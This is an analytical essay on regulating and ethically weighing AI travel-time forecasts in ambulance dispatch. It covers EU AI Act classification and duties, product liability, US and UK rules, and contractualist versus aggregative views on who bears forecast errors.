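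The European Commission accepts that argument for general background information, but not for a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case at hand. A forecast that ambulance A will reach this patient in 11 minutes is about the case at hand. If the rule is to send whichever ambulance can arrive soonest, the forecast practically determines which one is sent.

The company's best reply would be to cite a system that the Commission exempts, which shows a commander at an emergency site where the casualties are and what their body temperature is. That system is exempt because it presents existing facts without evaluating them. But a travel time is a prediction, and a list of ambulances sorted by travel time is a ranking, which the Commission considers unlikely to be a narrow procedural task. The ranked list should therefore count as high-risk. A wall map of current congestion, with no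 times for particular ambulances, has a much stronger case for exemption.

Two of the Commission's other examples show how small the difference between exempt and high-risk software can be. The Commission exempts software that interprets wildfire or flood risk to help decide where to place firefighters in advance, because analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the result. It treats wildfire software as high-risk if the software clearly recommends where to send staff, even though people still make the decision. A supplier might be tempted to avoid the high-risk category by deleting the word "recommended" from the screen without changing anything else.

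The exemption is also unavailable when a system profiles people, which includes predicting their performance at work. A forecasting system that learns each ambulance driver's usual speed might lose the exemption, even if nobody built it to assess drivers.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must write down its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, but if a provider reads them broadly, a control room may not find out until a regulator or court reviews that reading.

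### Route planners, traffic feeds and traffic lights

A route planner that guides an ambulance the control room has already chosen doesn't dispatch anything in the ordinary sense. One high-risk example in the draft is a system that both classifies emergency calls and routes responders. Classifying calls is enough to put a system on the high-risk list, so the example doesn't show whether routing alone would be enough. If the planner also sends its travel times to the control room for ranking ambulances, it becomes part of the dispatch system.

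This distinction is strange from the patient's point of view. The satnav error in the Corey Seymour case caused as long a delay as many wrong choices of ambulance would. The distinction makes more sense as a way to keep consumer satnavs out of the high-risk category.

Whether point 5(d) covers a general traffic feed depends mostly on what the supplier tells customers. If a company presents its feed as suitable for any kind of routing and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the feed's purpose, especially if they are foreseeable. Excluding emergency use in the terms of service wouldn't help a company whose sales brochure shows an ambulance. If a company sells only to commuters and delivery firms and excludes emergency use in all its documents, its feed would probably fall outside point 5(d).

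Most entries in Annex III cover systems "intended to be used" for something. The Commission's draft notes that point 5(d) is an exception but doesn't explain the consequences. A lawyer could argue that a feed falls under point 5(d) if an ambulance service actually uses it for dispatch, whatever the supplier intended. The rest of the draft supports the opposite reading, because the classification in all its examples depends on the intended purpose.

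Point 2 of Annex III also covers safety components in road traffic management. The European Commission limits this to road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems that an EU country has officially identified as critical. One of its examples is AI that adjusts traffic lights. Another is a control system that gives some road users priority, included partly because a malfunction could block ambulances. A green wave like Hong Kong's would probably qualify if such an authority ran it with AI, but software that only analyses traffic flow would not. An ambulance service isn't a road authority, so point 2 will rarely apply to its forecasts.

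In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and made the idea of a safety component harder to apply. Software used only for purposes such as service efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A traffic authority may buy a forecast only to reduce congestion, but a failure of the forecast could delay an ambulance. The Commission published its draft two months before the amendment, and the final version should specify which rule takes precedence in such a case.

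### When the ambulance service becomes the provider

Under Article 25, an ambulance service becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of an existing AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk, even if it wrote none of the software. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk task. A control room that built a commuter traffic forecast into its dispatch software could also become a provider.

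The service would then have to compile technical documentation, declare that the system complies with the Act and register it. This would be close to impossible without the supplier's help if the service had never seen how the forecast works.

The European Parliament and Council addressed part of this problem in July. The original provider must now give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow technical access for testing. That is most of what an ambulance service would want from a traffic company. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The statement that keeps a traffic company out of the high-risk category can therefore also free it from the duty to help the ambulance service.

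Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it, including tools and services, to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. It exempts only suppliers that offer free, open-source tools to the public, so it should cover a company that sells traffic speeds under contract, even if the feed itself isn't AI.

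The Act doesn't specify the agreement's terms, so a powerful supplier could offer very little or refuse to sell to emergency services at all. But because the Act requires an agreement, the supplier can't dismiss a request for version numbers and notice of changes as unusual.

### What the duties would change in a control room

The Act's main duties address many of the weaknesses in travel-time forecasts, but they often require less than an investigator or a patient would need.

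Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. The Act doesn't set those thresholds, so a company could meet a target it chose itself, such as average error over all trips. That average could hide large errors on emergency trips, which made up only about a ninth of the trips in the Skåne test. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. A control room can then at least compare the declared figure with its own arrival times.

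Article 10 requires training data that represent the place where the service will use the system and are as free of errors as possible. This favours training on local records over using a model trained in another city, but local records will still include few trips on rare routes. The requirement to limit errors could also encourage cleaning that wrongly deletes the record of an ambulance stuck in a flood as an error.

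Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after their release. The provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This duty fits forecasts that keep overestimating a travel time because the control room never sends the ambulance whose trip would correct them. The provider might comply by checking these forecasts against other vehicles' trips on the same roads.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is too short for many investigations. The coroner's report on Darryl Johnson came about thirteen months after he died, and a service that kept its logs only for the legal minimum could have deleted them by then. Article 12 also doesn't specifically require a control room to save the forecasts for ambulances it didn't send, so a service should write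 that requirement into its contract.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. But training has worked poorly against automation bias, so a control room could meet these requirements and still have dispatchers who miss most of the system's errors, and the Act doesn't require the control room to measure how many they catch.

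Deployers must also monitor how the system performs, stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and tell the provider. Under the Act as passed in 2024, a provider that suspects its system contributed to a death must report this to the authorities within ten days of learning of it. The duty applies on suspicion alone, which matters because a delay can rarely be proved fatal.

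Before first using a high-risk dispatch system, a public ambulance service or a private company providing a public service must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment covers who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the service will do if things go wrong. An honest assessment would name the villages where forecasts are least reliable. Under the July amendments, services can reuse parts of their data-protection assessment and are due to receive a questionnaire template from the EU's AI Office. This saves work but also makes it easier to fill in the form without considering those villages.

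For uses under point 5, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to check any of this before a sale. A provider that follows official European standards is legally presumed to comply, but most of those standards don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

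### A start in December 2027, or 2030

The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties will apply to dispatch from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* says emergency organisations will need to review some of their practices, and the delay gives them sixteen more months to do so.

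Under the rule as the European Commission described it in a May draft, the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the text, gives the same deadline. The Omnibus has since revised this grace period, and the 2026 cut-off has presumably moved with the new start date.

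A public control room could therefore keep using an old dispatch system for more than two and a half years after the new duties begin. A private ambulance company might never have to make its old system comply, since the 2030 deadline covers only systems for public authorities. The rule also gives providers a reason not to redesign old systems, even where a redesign would make them safer. It is unclear whether retraining a forecast every month would count as a significant change.

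### Who pays after a death

A bereaved family may get compensation under the Product Liability Directive of 2024 (Directive 2024/2853), which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The AI Act doesn't provide for such compensation. The directive treats software as a product, including AI and software that runs on a supplier's computers. The family must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can't use its contract with the ambulance service to exclude this liability to the family.

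The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a service that can count as part of a product. The service counts only if the manufacturer controls it, for instance by supplying it or agreeing to its use. A company that sells dispatch software with a traffic feed included can be liable for faults in both. If the ambulance service buys the feed separately and connects it without the manufacturer's agreement, the feed may fall outside the directive, which doesn't cover services on their own or information. An address list would probably count as information too.

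Several rules help a family that can't inspect the software. Once the family has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the family suffered. A breach of the AI Act could qualify, but not before the Act's duties apply in December 2027. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the family shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

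These rules help families uncover a secret forecast more than they help them prove that it caused a death. In the earlier example, the one-minute delay had about a 2% chance of having made the difference, which is too low for a family to call it a likely cause. A court may also presume causation when a proven defect typically causes the kind of harm that occurred, and a death after a late ambulance might fit. But the supplier could cite the Amsterdam survival curve in response. A patient who waited ten extra minutes and recovered fully would have no claim.

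The directive covers manufacturers, but a claim that the ambulance service was careless depends on national law. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

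That loss matters for dispatch, but only to a limited extent. The proposal could have helped a family show that a service's failure to test an update led to a wrong forecast. The family would still have had to prove that the wrong forecast led to the death, which is usually harder.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The nearest American equivalent is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office sent to federal agencies in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A forecast that determines which ambulance goes seems to fit this definition, even if a dispatcher approves the choice. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. They had to stop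 using systems that didn't meet these requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

The memorandum's requirements resemble those of the AI Act, but they apply to federal agencies, and cities, counties, hospitals and private companies run most American ambulances. New York's fire department, for example, doesn't have to follow them when it uses a model such as EMVAID.

British coroners can write to anyone able to act, without having to decide whether a product is AI, whether it is high-risk or who counts as its provider. Ordnance Survey, Apple, Google and TomTom have all explained themselves in response to such letters. The recipient must reply, but the coroner can't order it to change anything. The process also starts only after a death, so it is a poor way to find a forecast that makes many patients wait an extra minute each.

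### What a family could find out

The unannounced update that dropped slow-moving phones and made a jammed street look clear can show which parts of the accountability gap these laws close. In this example, the update happens in an EU country after December 2027, the dispatch system is new, and the software company supplies the traffic feed as part of that system.

If the patient survived, they could ask the ambulance service for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. Article 86 of the Act gives this right to people seriously affected by a high-risk system's output. The service could explain that the software ranked ambulance A first and why the dispatcher accepted that ranking, but it could explain why the software forecast a clear street only if the supplier had told it. It is uncertain whether relatives could use this right if the patient died.

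The authorities could get further, because they could demand the software company's documentation and ask how it had tested the update. The company would have a legal duty to monitor its product and correct faults, so it could no longer disclaim responsibility for what happens on the street. These powers and duties close much of the public accountability gap and the active responsibility gap. The culpability gap may remain, because the company might have tested the update carefully and still missed that street. Under product liability, the family could be compensated without proving that anyone was to blame, provided they can prove the defect and the harm.

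The result is much worse if the ambulance service bought the feed separately from a company that had excluded emergency use. The service may then be the provider, with a legal duty to document a forecast it can't inspect. The traffic company could refuse to help because it had forbidden this use, and the feed might not count as a product. Legal responsibility would then fall on the organisation that knew least about the fault.

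A service can avoid most of this by buying the dispatch software and the feed from one company, under a contract that makes that company the provider of both. The service would then depend more on a single supplier, and it would still need its fixed districts in case that supplier fails.

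## How to weigh the harms of a wrong forecast

A forecast that gets ambulances to most patients sooner will get them to some patients later, so a service that adopts one has to decide how much delay for a few is acceptable. Suppose a service that dispatches ambulances by fixed district reaches each of 1,000 people in cardiac arrest in 6 minutes. With a forecast, it reaches 900 of them in 5 minutes but sends the wrong ambulance to the other 100, who wait 10 minutes.

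If no one gives CPR before the crew arrives, expected survivors rise from about 137 to 163 on the Amsterdam survival curve. For 900 patients, the chance of survival rises from 13.7% to 17.7%, which adds 35.5 expected survivors. For the other 100, it falls from 13.7% to 4.6%, which removes 9.1.

The forecast could be much worse and still save lives, because the gain disappears only when the share of patients who wait 10 minutes reaches about 30%. The gain is more sensitive to what happens before the crew arrives. If a bystander started CPR after one minute in every case, the fuller version of the formula predicts about 261 survivors with fixed districts and 277 with the forecast, so the gain falls from 26 survivors to 16.

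### Who the hundred are

If nobody can predict whom the wrong forecasts will affect, each of the 1,000 people has a 90% chance of a 5-minute wait and a 10% chance of a 10-minute wait. Their chance of survival is then 16.3%, compared with 13.7% under fixed districts, so everyone has reason beforehand to prefer the forecast, including the people it will later harm. The service can truthfully tell those people's families that it chose what was best for them, given what anyone could have known.

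Suppose the hundred all live in one district, across a bridge where the forecast is always too optimistic. The total is still 163 survivors, but the residents' chance of survival is 4.6% with the forecast and 13.7% without it. The service can't truthfully tell them that the policy was ever in their interest.

Real errors probably fall between these extremes. In Skåne, the prediction intervals failed most often on long trips, so some of the people at risk were identifiable in advance.

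### Counting survivors and giving priority

Someone who simply adds up lives would adopt the forecast in both versions. The case for doing so is strong, because the extra survivors are as real as the people in the district and outnumber them.

A standard objection to adding up harms is that many small ones can outweigh a large one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. If only the total matters, enough headaches would outweigh Ann's life. The objection has less force here because lives are at stake on both sides.

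The survival curve causes a worse problem for dispatch, because the longer people already wait, the fewer deaths a further delay causes. If the district across the bridge already waited 8 minutes and the forecast added 4, survival would fall by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 9.1 if the wait started at 6. A service that counts only survivors will therefore tend to take ambulances away from the places it already serves worst.

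The usual correction is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In the invented case, the service would reject the forecast only if it gave a life in the district almost four times the weight of a life elsewhere. Even a rule under which every doubling of a person's chances counts equally, so that going from 5% to 10% counts as much as from 10% to 20%, would favour the forecast. The most extreme version gives weight only to the worst-off group, so it would reject the forecast even if 9 million people gained instead of 900.

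It is also hard to say who the worst off are. People who die of cardiac arrest are equally badly off wherever they lived, and fewer people die with the forecast. To protect the district, the service has to give priority to people with poor chances of survival. It must then explain why a poor chance is bad for someone apart from the death it may lead to. Residents might live in fear of a late ambulance, but that harm seems small compared with 26 lives.

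### What the service could justify to each person

Contractualism, most closely associated with T. M. Scanlon, rejects adding up harms across people. It holds that an action is right if one can justify it to every individual, so the service should compare the strongest individual complaint against each option and choose the option where that complaint is weakest. It is less clear what people can complain about when nobody knows yet whom a policy will harm.

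*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends ex ante contractualism, which bases each person's complaint on their prospects before the decision. In Frick's example, which Rüger sets out, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. The second gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of no protection. The third fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify from their genes.

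Frick prefers the 99.9% vaccine to the one that paralyses a leg, and either to the one that fails 1,000 identified children. That last vaccine should cause no more deaths than the 99.9% vaccine. But doctors who use the 99.9% vaccine can tell every family that it was the best choice for their child. If they used the other, they couldn't say this to the families of the 1,000.

Ex ante contractualism therefore supports the dispatch forecast when its errors could affect anyone, but not when they always affect the same district. Each resident there loses 9.1 percentage points if the service adopts the forecast, while people elsewhere lose 3.9 if it doesn't. The residents have the stronger complaint, however many people live elsewhere. Frick concedes that this goes too far when enough people live elsewhere, and would then also consider the total loss of life. Rüger replies that a theory that needs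 this kind of supplement may not add much.

Rüger's main objection is that Frick's view lets ignorance make a choice acceptable. Suppose the genetic tests found exactly 1,000 children whom the last vaccine would fail, but the hospital lost their names. As far as anyone knows, each child again has a 99.9% chance of survival, so on Frick's view the vaccine becomes acceptable, even though the same children die and the only change is that nobody can name them.

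He makes the point more vividly with an example in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at the one box that can't stop a bullet, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving those hostages with minor but permanent injuries. If you can see who is in the weak box, under contractualism you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain shoots at the weak box, at 9.62 on a ten-point scale of well-being compared with 9.52. On Frick's view, you should then let that person die to spare the others minor injuries.

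This would mean an ambulance service could make its policy acceptable by not checking which district loses. Frick's partial answer is that there are justifiable limits to what anyone must spend on finding out who will be harmed. That excuse works for an expensive genetic test, but an ambulance service already has its arrival times. If they vary as much as Skåne's, about 50 calls before the change and 50 after would usually be enough to detect a four-minute increase in one district.

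*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's complaints by the objective risk they face instead of by a risk that depends on what others know. The district's residents would then have the same complaint whether or not anyone had checked. But Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist. For example, the crash that blocks the bridge tonight may seem random only because nobody knows that a driver is about to fall asleep.

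In another version of contractualism, the strength of a complaint depends on what actually happens to people. This version doesn't reward ignorance, but it doesn't protect the district either. Some people will die if the service adopts the forecast and others will die if it doesn't, so the strongest complaints on each side are equally strong. Rüger notes that Scanlon lets the number of people on each side break such a tie, which here favours using the forecast.

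The service can still owe something to the people a policy harms, even if everyone had reason to accept that policy. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims should be compensated for the harm they suffered, and not just for the risk, which it calls the callousness objection. Under that theory, the service could tell a family whose relative waited 10 minutes only that the risk had been worth taking.

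A different approach starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. A policy may override that right only if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. To meet this condition, the service could station another ambulance in a district exposed to the risk so that its residents benefit too. But it is hard to decide what the "system" includes. If it includes the city's hospitals and roads, the service could claim that almost any policy is part of a system that benefits almost everyone.

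Van de Poel (2025) points out that governments often face moral uncertainty of this kind, such as whether to seek the greatest good for the greatest number or protect individual rights. A service may not have to settle the question if it can identify the district that the forecast would make worse off. If it keeps the old rule there and uses the forecast everywhere else, expected survivors rise to about 173, and nobody is worse off than before. Someone holding any of these views would prefer this to using the forecast everywhere.

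### Why targets and survival disagree

Services rarely count survivors when they judge a dispatch method. According to *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026), many services and researchers use the average response time or the time within which a given share of calls get an ambulance. In the invented case, which method looks better depends on the measure used.

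| Measure | Fixed districts | Forecast | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | Forecast |
| Reached within 5 minutes | 0% | 90% | Forecast |
| Reached within 8 minutes | 100% | 90% | Fixed districts |
| Reached within 12 minutes | 100% | 100% | Equal |
| Longest wait | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | Fixed districts |
| Expected survivors | 137 | 163 | Forecast |

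The average response time can also be misleading. If the forecast delayed 25% of patients instead of 10%, the average would rise to 6.25 minutes, but expected survivors would still be about 144, seven more than with fixed districts.

The same disagreement can arise over a single call when one ambulance is less predictable than the other. Suppose again that ambulance A will take 5 to 15 minutes and ambulance B 10 to 12, but now with every time in each range equally likely. A 12-minute target still favours B, which is certain to meet it, while A has a 70% chance. But for a patient in cardiac arrest without CPR, the survival curve gives an expected chance of survival of 6.1% with A and 3.5% with B.

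A is a minute faster on average, but that explains less than half of the difference. The rest comes from the curve getting flatter. If A always took exactly 10 minutes, the patient's chance would be 4.6%. Arriving five minutes earlier adds 13.1 percentage points, and arriving five minutes later takes away only 3.5, so the uncertainty helps the patient. Even if A left two minutes late and took 7 to 17 minutes, the patient's chance would be about the same as with B, though A would meet the target only half the time.

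A control room that sends B in this case puts its performance figures ahead of the patient's interests. The same patient could gain or lose from the choice, so it doesn't raise the difficulties of trading one person's life for another's.

The answer reverses when the harm sets in suddenly. If a caller is trapped in a car that will be under water in 12 minutes, B is certain to save them, while A has a 70% chance. The target is the right measure in this case. In general, an unpredictable ambulance is worth the risk if each extra minute does less harm than the one before, and a reliable one is better if each extra minute does more.

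Some conditions may fall in between. *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025), a dissertation on New York, states that each minute of delay in treating a stroke destroys 2 million brain cells. If every minute does the same amount of damage, only the average delay matters, and A is better by one minute.

For most emergencies other than cardiac arrest, nobody knows how harm grows with delay. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* reports that studies of these other conditions often found no statistically significant relationship between response time and survival. Delays may still do harm, since a study can miss a small effect and survival doesn't measure pain or lasting disability. The paper's models let the measure vary with the type of emergency, the crew and its equipment. This seems the right approach, but a control room can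 apply it only if the call-taker has identified the emergency correctly.

### Whether a machine's error counts for more

Some people will feel that the nine extra deaths among the hundred are worse than nine deaths under the old method, because an ambulance would have reached those patients in 6 minutes instead of 10 if the service hadn't changed its rule. Many people believe that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal one, and a service that agrees should require more than a small net gain before it switches.

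The new method's harms are also less well understood. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* observes that, for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. The failures of fixed districts are familiar, but the estimate that a forecast will delay only 100 patients in 1,000 could be wrong.

The opposite answer is that an ambulance service can't avoid choosing, because it has to send someone to every call and somebody also chose the old rule of fixed districts. Deaths from keeping that rule are just as real, even if nobody made a decision that night. In the area covered by the Hong Kong replays, the delays from following Google's forecast would mean roughly three extra deaths from cardiac arrest in a decade. The same calculation gives about 35 for fixed districts, but they suit that area badly, so the gap is probably smaller for the city as a whole.

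This second answer is more convincing. The difference between causing harm and allowing it makes sense for a passer-by, who has no duty to act, but much less for an organisation whose job is to send help. Doubt about the forecast is a good reason to test it before relying on it, but not to give its victims extra weight once the tests have shown how many there are. In the invented case, using the forecast would still be clearly better even if each death it caused counted twice.

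### People outside the call

Sending a second ambulance in case the forecast for the first is wrong could leave the next patient waiting. Suppose the first ambulance will take 8 minutes and the second has a one in five chance of arriving two minutes earlier. Sending the second raises the chance of survival for a patient in cardiac arrest by about 1.1 percentage points. But if someone else nearby has a cardiac arrest before the second ambulance is free, that person may wait 10 minutes instead of 6, which lowers their chance of survival by 9.1 points. Sending the second ambulance saves more lives as long as the chance of another cardiac arrest nearby in that time is below about one in eight.

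In Hong Kong, it is probably far lower. Lin and colleagues started with records of 72,157 cardiac arrests there over ten years. With the city's current 41 ambulance depots, that works out to about a 1% chance of a new cardiac arrest in an average depot's area in any half hour. At that rate, 10,000 such decisions would save about 114 people and lead to about nine deaths. There would be even fewer deaths if the depot had other ambulances free, as it may.

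The calculation is less favourable than it looks because it leaves out patients with other conditions, who are far more numerous. The harm of delaying their care is largely unknown. Lin and colleagues also include the time an ambulance loses when the control room recalls it before it arrives, and the cost of moving other ambulances to cover for it.

Some people would favour the current patient even if the expected outcome were worse, because that patient is known and the next one is only a possibility. Frick defends a similar preference using the example of Jones, a trapped miner. Rescuing Jones would use money that could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones would otherwise face certain death, which gives him a stronger claim than any of the others.

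The preference applies poorly to dispatch. The current patient stands to gain only 1.1 percentage points from a second ambulance, far less than Jones, who would be saved from certain death. The control room also makes the same choice thousands of times, so some of the "possible" patients will certainly exist. Frick himself would leave Jones and make the mine safer if there were 1,000 other miners and 20 of them were expected to die.

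Ambulance crashes also endanger other road users. *Analysis of Ground Ambulance Crash Data From 2012 to 2018* reports an average of 24.7 fatal ambulance crashes a year in the United States, with 28.4 deaths. About 60% of those killed, or 17 people a year, were outside the ambulance, mostly in other vehicles. Just under half of the fatal crashes happened during emergency use.

Those numbers are small for a country of that size, and using a siren on the way to a patient also appears to add little risk. In US records of 19 million emergency responses, ambulances crashed on 5.4 of every 100,000 trips to the scene with lights and sirens, and on 4.6 without them. At the higher rate, 10,000 extra ambulance trips would lead to about half a crash on average, and few crashes are fatal. The benefit of a faster response clearly outweighs this risk for cardiac arrest, but may not for a sprained ankle.

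*Driving the ambulance*, a review of the research, found that high speeds and harsh braking raise the risk of a crash, but that the evidence on sirens is mixed. Using a forecast to send an ambulance with less distance to travel could reduce the risk of a crash. The forecast could also increase that risk if crews see a predicted arrival time on their screen and drive more aggressively to meet it.

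*Lights and Sirens Use by EMS* (2017), a US federal report, suggests thinking of lights and sirens as a medical treatment, with benefits and with side effects that include crashes, hearing loss among crews and distress for patients. A good forecast could help by estimating how much time the siren would save on a particular trip. If the siren would save 40 seconds for someone who can safely wait an hour, the crew should leave it off.

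A run of green lights for the ambulance also makes other drivers wait. If 500 cars each stop for an extra 40 seconds, their drivers lose about five and a half hours in total. Weighing that total against a patient's life repeats the mistake in the headache example, since no driver loses more than 40 seconds. Those 40 seconds could matter to a driver who is rushing someone to hospital, but the signals can't distinguish that driver from a commuter.

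Better software might avoid much of this conflict. The New York dissertation describes EMVLight, a system that plans an ambulance's route and controls the traffic lights together. In simulation, it made emergency vehicles 42.6% faster and improved travel for other vehicles by 23.5%. Both gains depend on the traffic-light system it replaces, so a city whose lights already work well would probably gain less.

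### Unequal waits before and after a forecast

The invented case began with everyone waiting 6 minutes, but in every real city some people already wait longer than others. The New York dissertation found that the causes of delay differ between boroughs. Manhattan is congested, while Staten Island has few junctions with traffic lights.

A traffic forecast could help Manhattan more than Staten Island, because it can route ambulances around a queue but can't add a junction. The average wait would improve while Staten Island fell further behind. This inequality is easier to defend than making Staten Island's ambulances slower, because nobody would wait longer than before. But the city would then have a stronger reason to direct new spending to Staten Island, where the dissertation's proposals for better-placed ambulance stations and redesigned junctions might help more.

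Emily James, a paramedic, describes a worse outcome in *Why Emergency Management’s AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements*, an opinion piece in the trade journal DRJ. In her hypothetical county, software decides where ambulances wait to minimise the average response time. The average improves and officials report the success, but response times get longer in a low-income area that already had slower service than the rest of the county.

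Nobody in her example intends to favor wealthier areas. The software learns from records that reflect decades of decisions about where to put stations and staff. If it then concentrates ambulances in wealthier areas, the fast responses there are added to the data for the next round of training. She offers no evidence that this has happened to a real ambulance service, but it follows from how such software works, and the flattening survival curve makes it more likely. Even a service that used expected survivors instead of the average could end up favoring wealthier areas.

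James also explains why complaints are unlikely to reveal the problem. A person turned down for a loan by a bank's software gets a letter, but a person whose ambulance comes four minutes late because of where software placed it doesn't learn that software was involved. The ambulance service therefore has to look for patterns in the delays itself.

### A procedure for deciding

A service can't resolve these disagreements by calculation, but it can be open about how it chooses. The following steps use information that most control rooms have or could collect.

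1. Name the baseline. The service should compare the forecast with the existing method as it performs in today's traffic, on the same calls. It should also test a cheap improvement to the existing method, such as redrawing the districts, because almost any software will look good next to a map that nobody has updated for twenty years.

2. Count survivors. For cardiac arrest, the service should use several survival curves and try different assumptions about bystander CPR, since that alone cut the gain from 26 to 16 in the invented case. For other conditions, it should report waiting times by urgency and admit that it can't convert them into lives. The count should include the next patient and people injured in crashes.

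3. List who loses. James wants services to report results by area, income, race and primary language, and to check the training data for existing inequalities before the software goes live. Some groups will appear to lose by chance. If a service tests 40 districts where nothing has changed, about two will seem to have changed at the usual 5% threshold, one of them for the worse. It should check those districts again with new calls before acting.

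4. Set a floor. One possible rule is that no district's average wait may rise by more than 30 seconds. This can cost lives elsewhere. Suppose that keeping the losing district at 6 minutes ties up an ambulance, so that the other 900 patients wait 5.5 minutes instead of 5. Expected survivors then come to about 154, compared with 163 without the floor and 137 under the old method. A floor based on past waits also preserves past inequality, so districts that already wait longest need a target for improvement as well. The service should decide beforehand how many lives elsewhere would justify breaking the floor, since even Frick accepts that numbers must count at some point.

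5. Publish the trade-off. In this case, the service would announce that it expects 17 more survivors per 1,000 cardiac arrests than before, and that it gave up about ten more to avoid longer waits in one district. Residents of that district and of the rest of the city could then challenge the decision through a formal channel, as James recommends, and the service would have to defend those two numbers to both.
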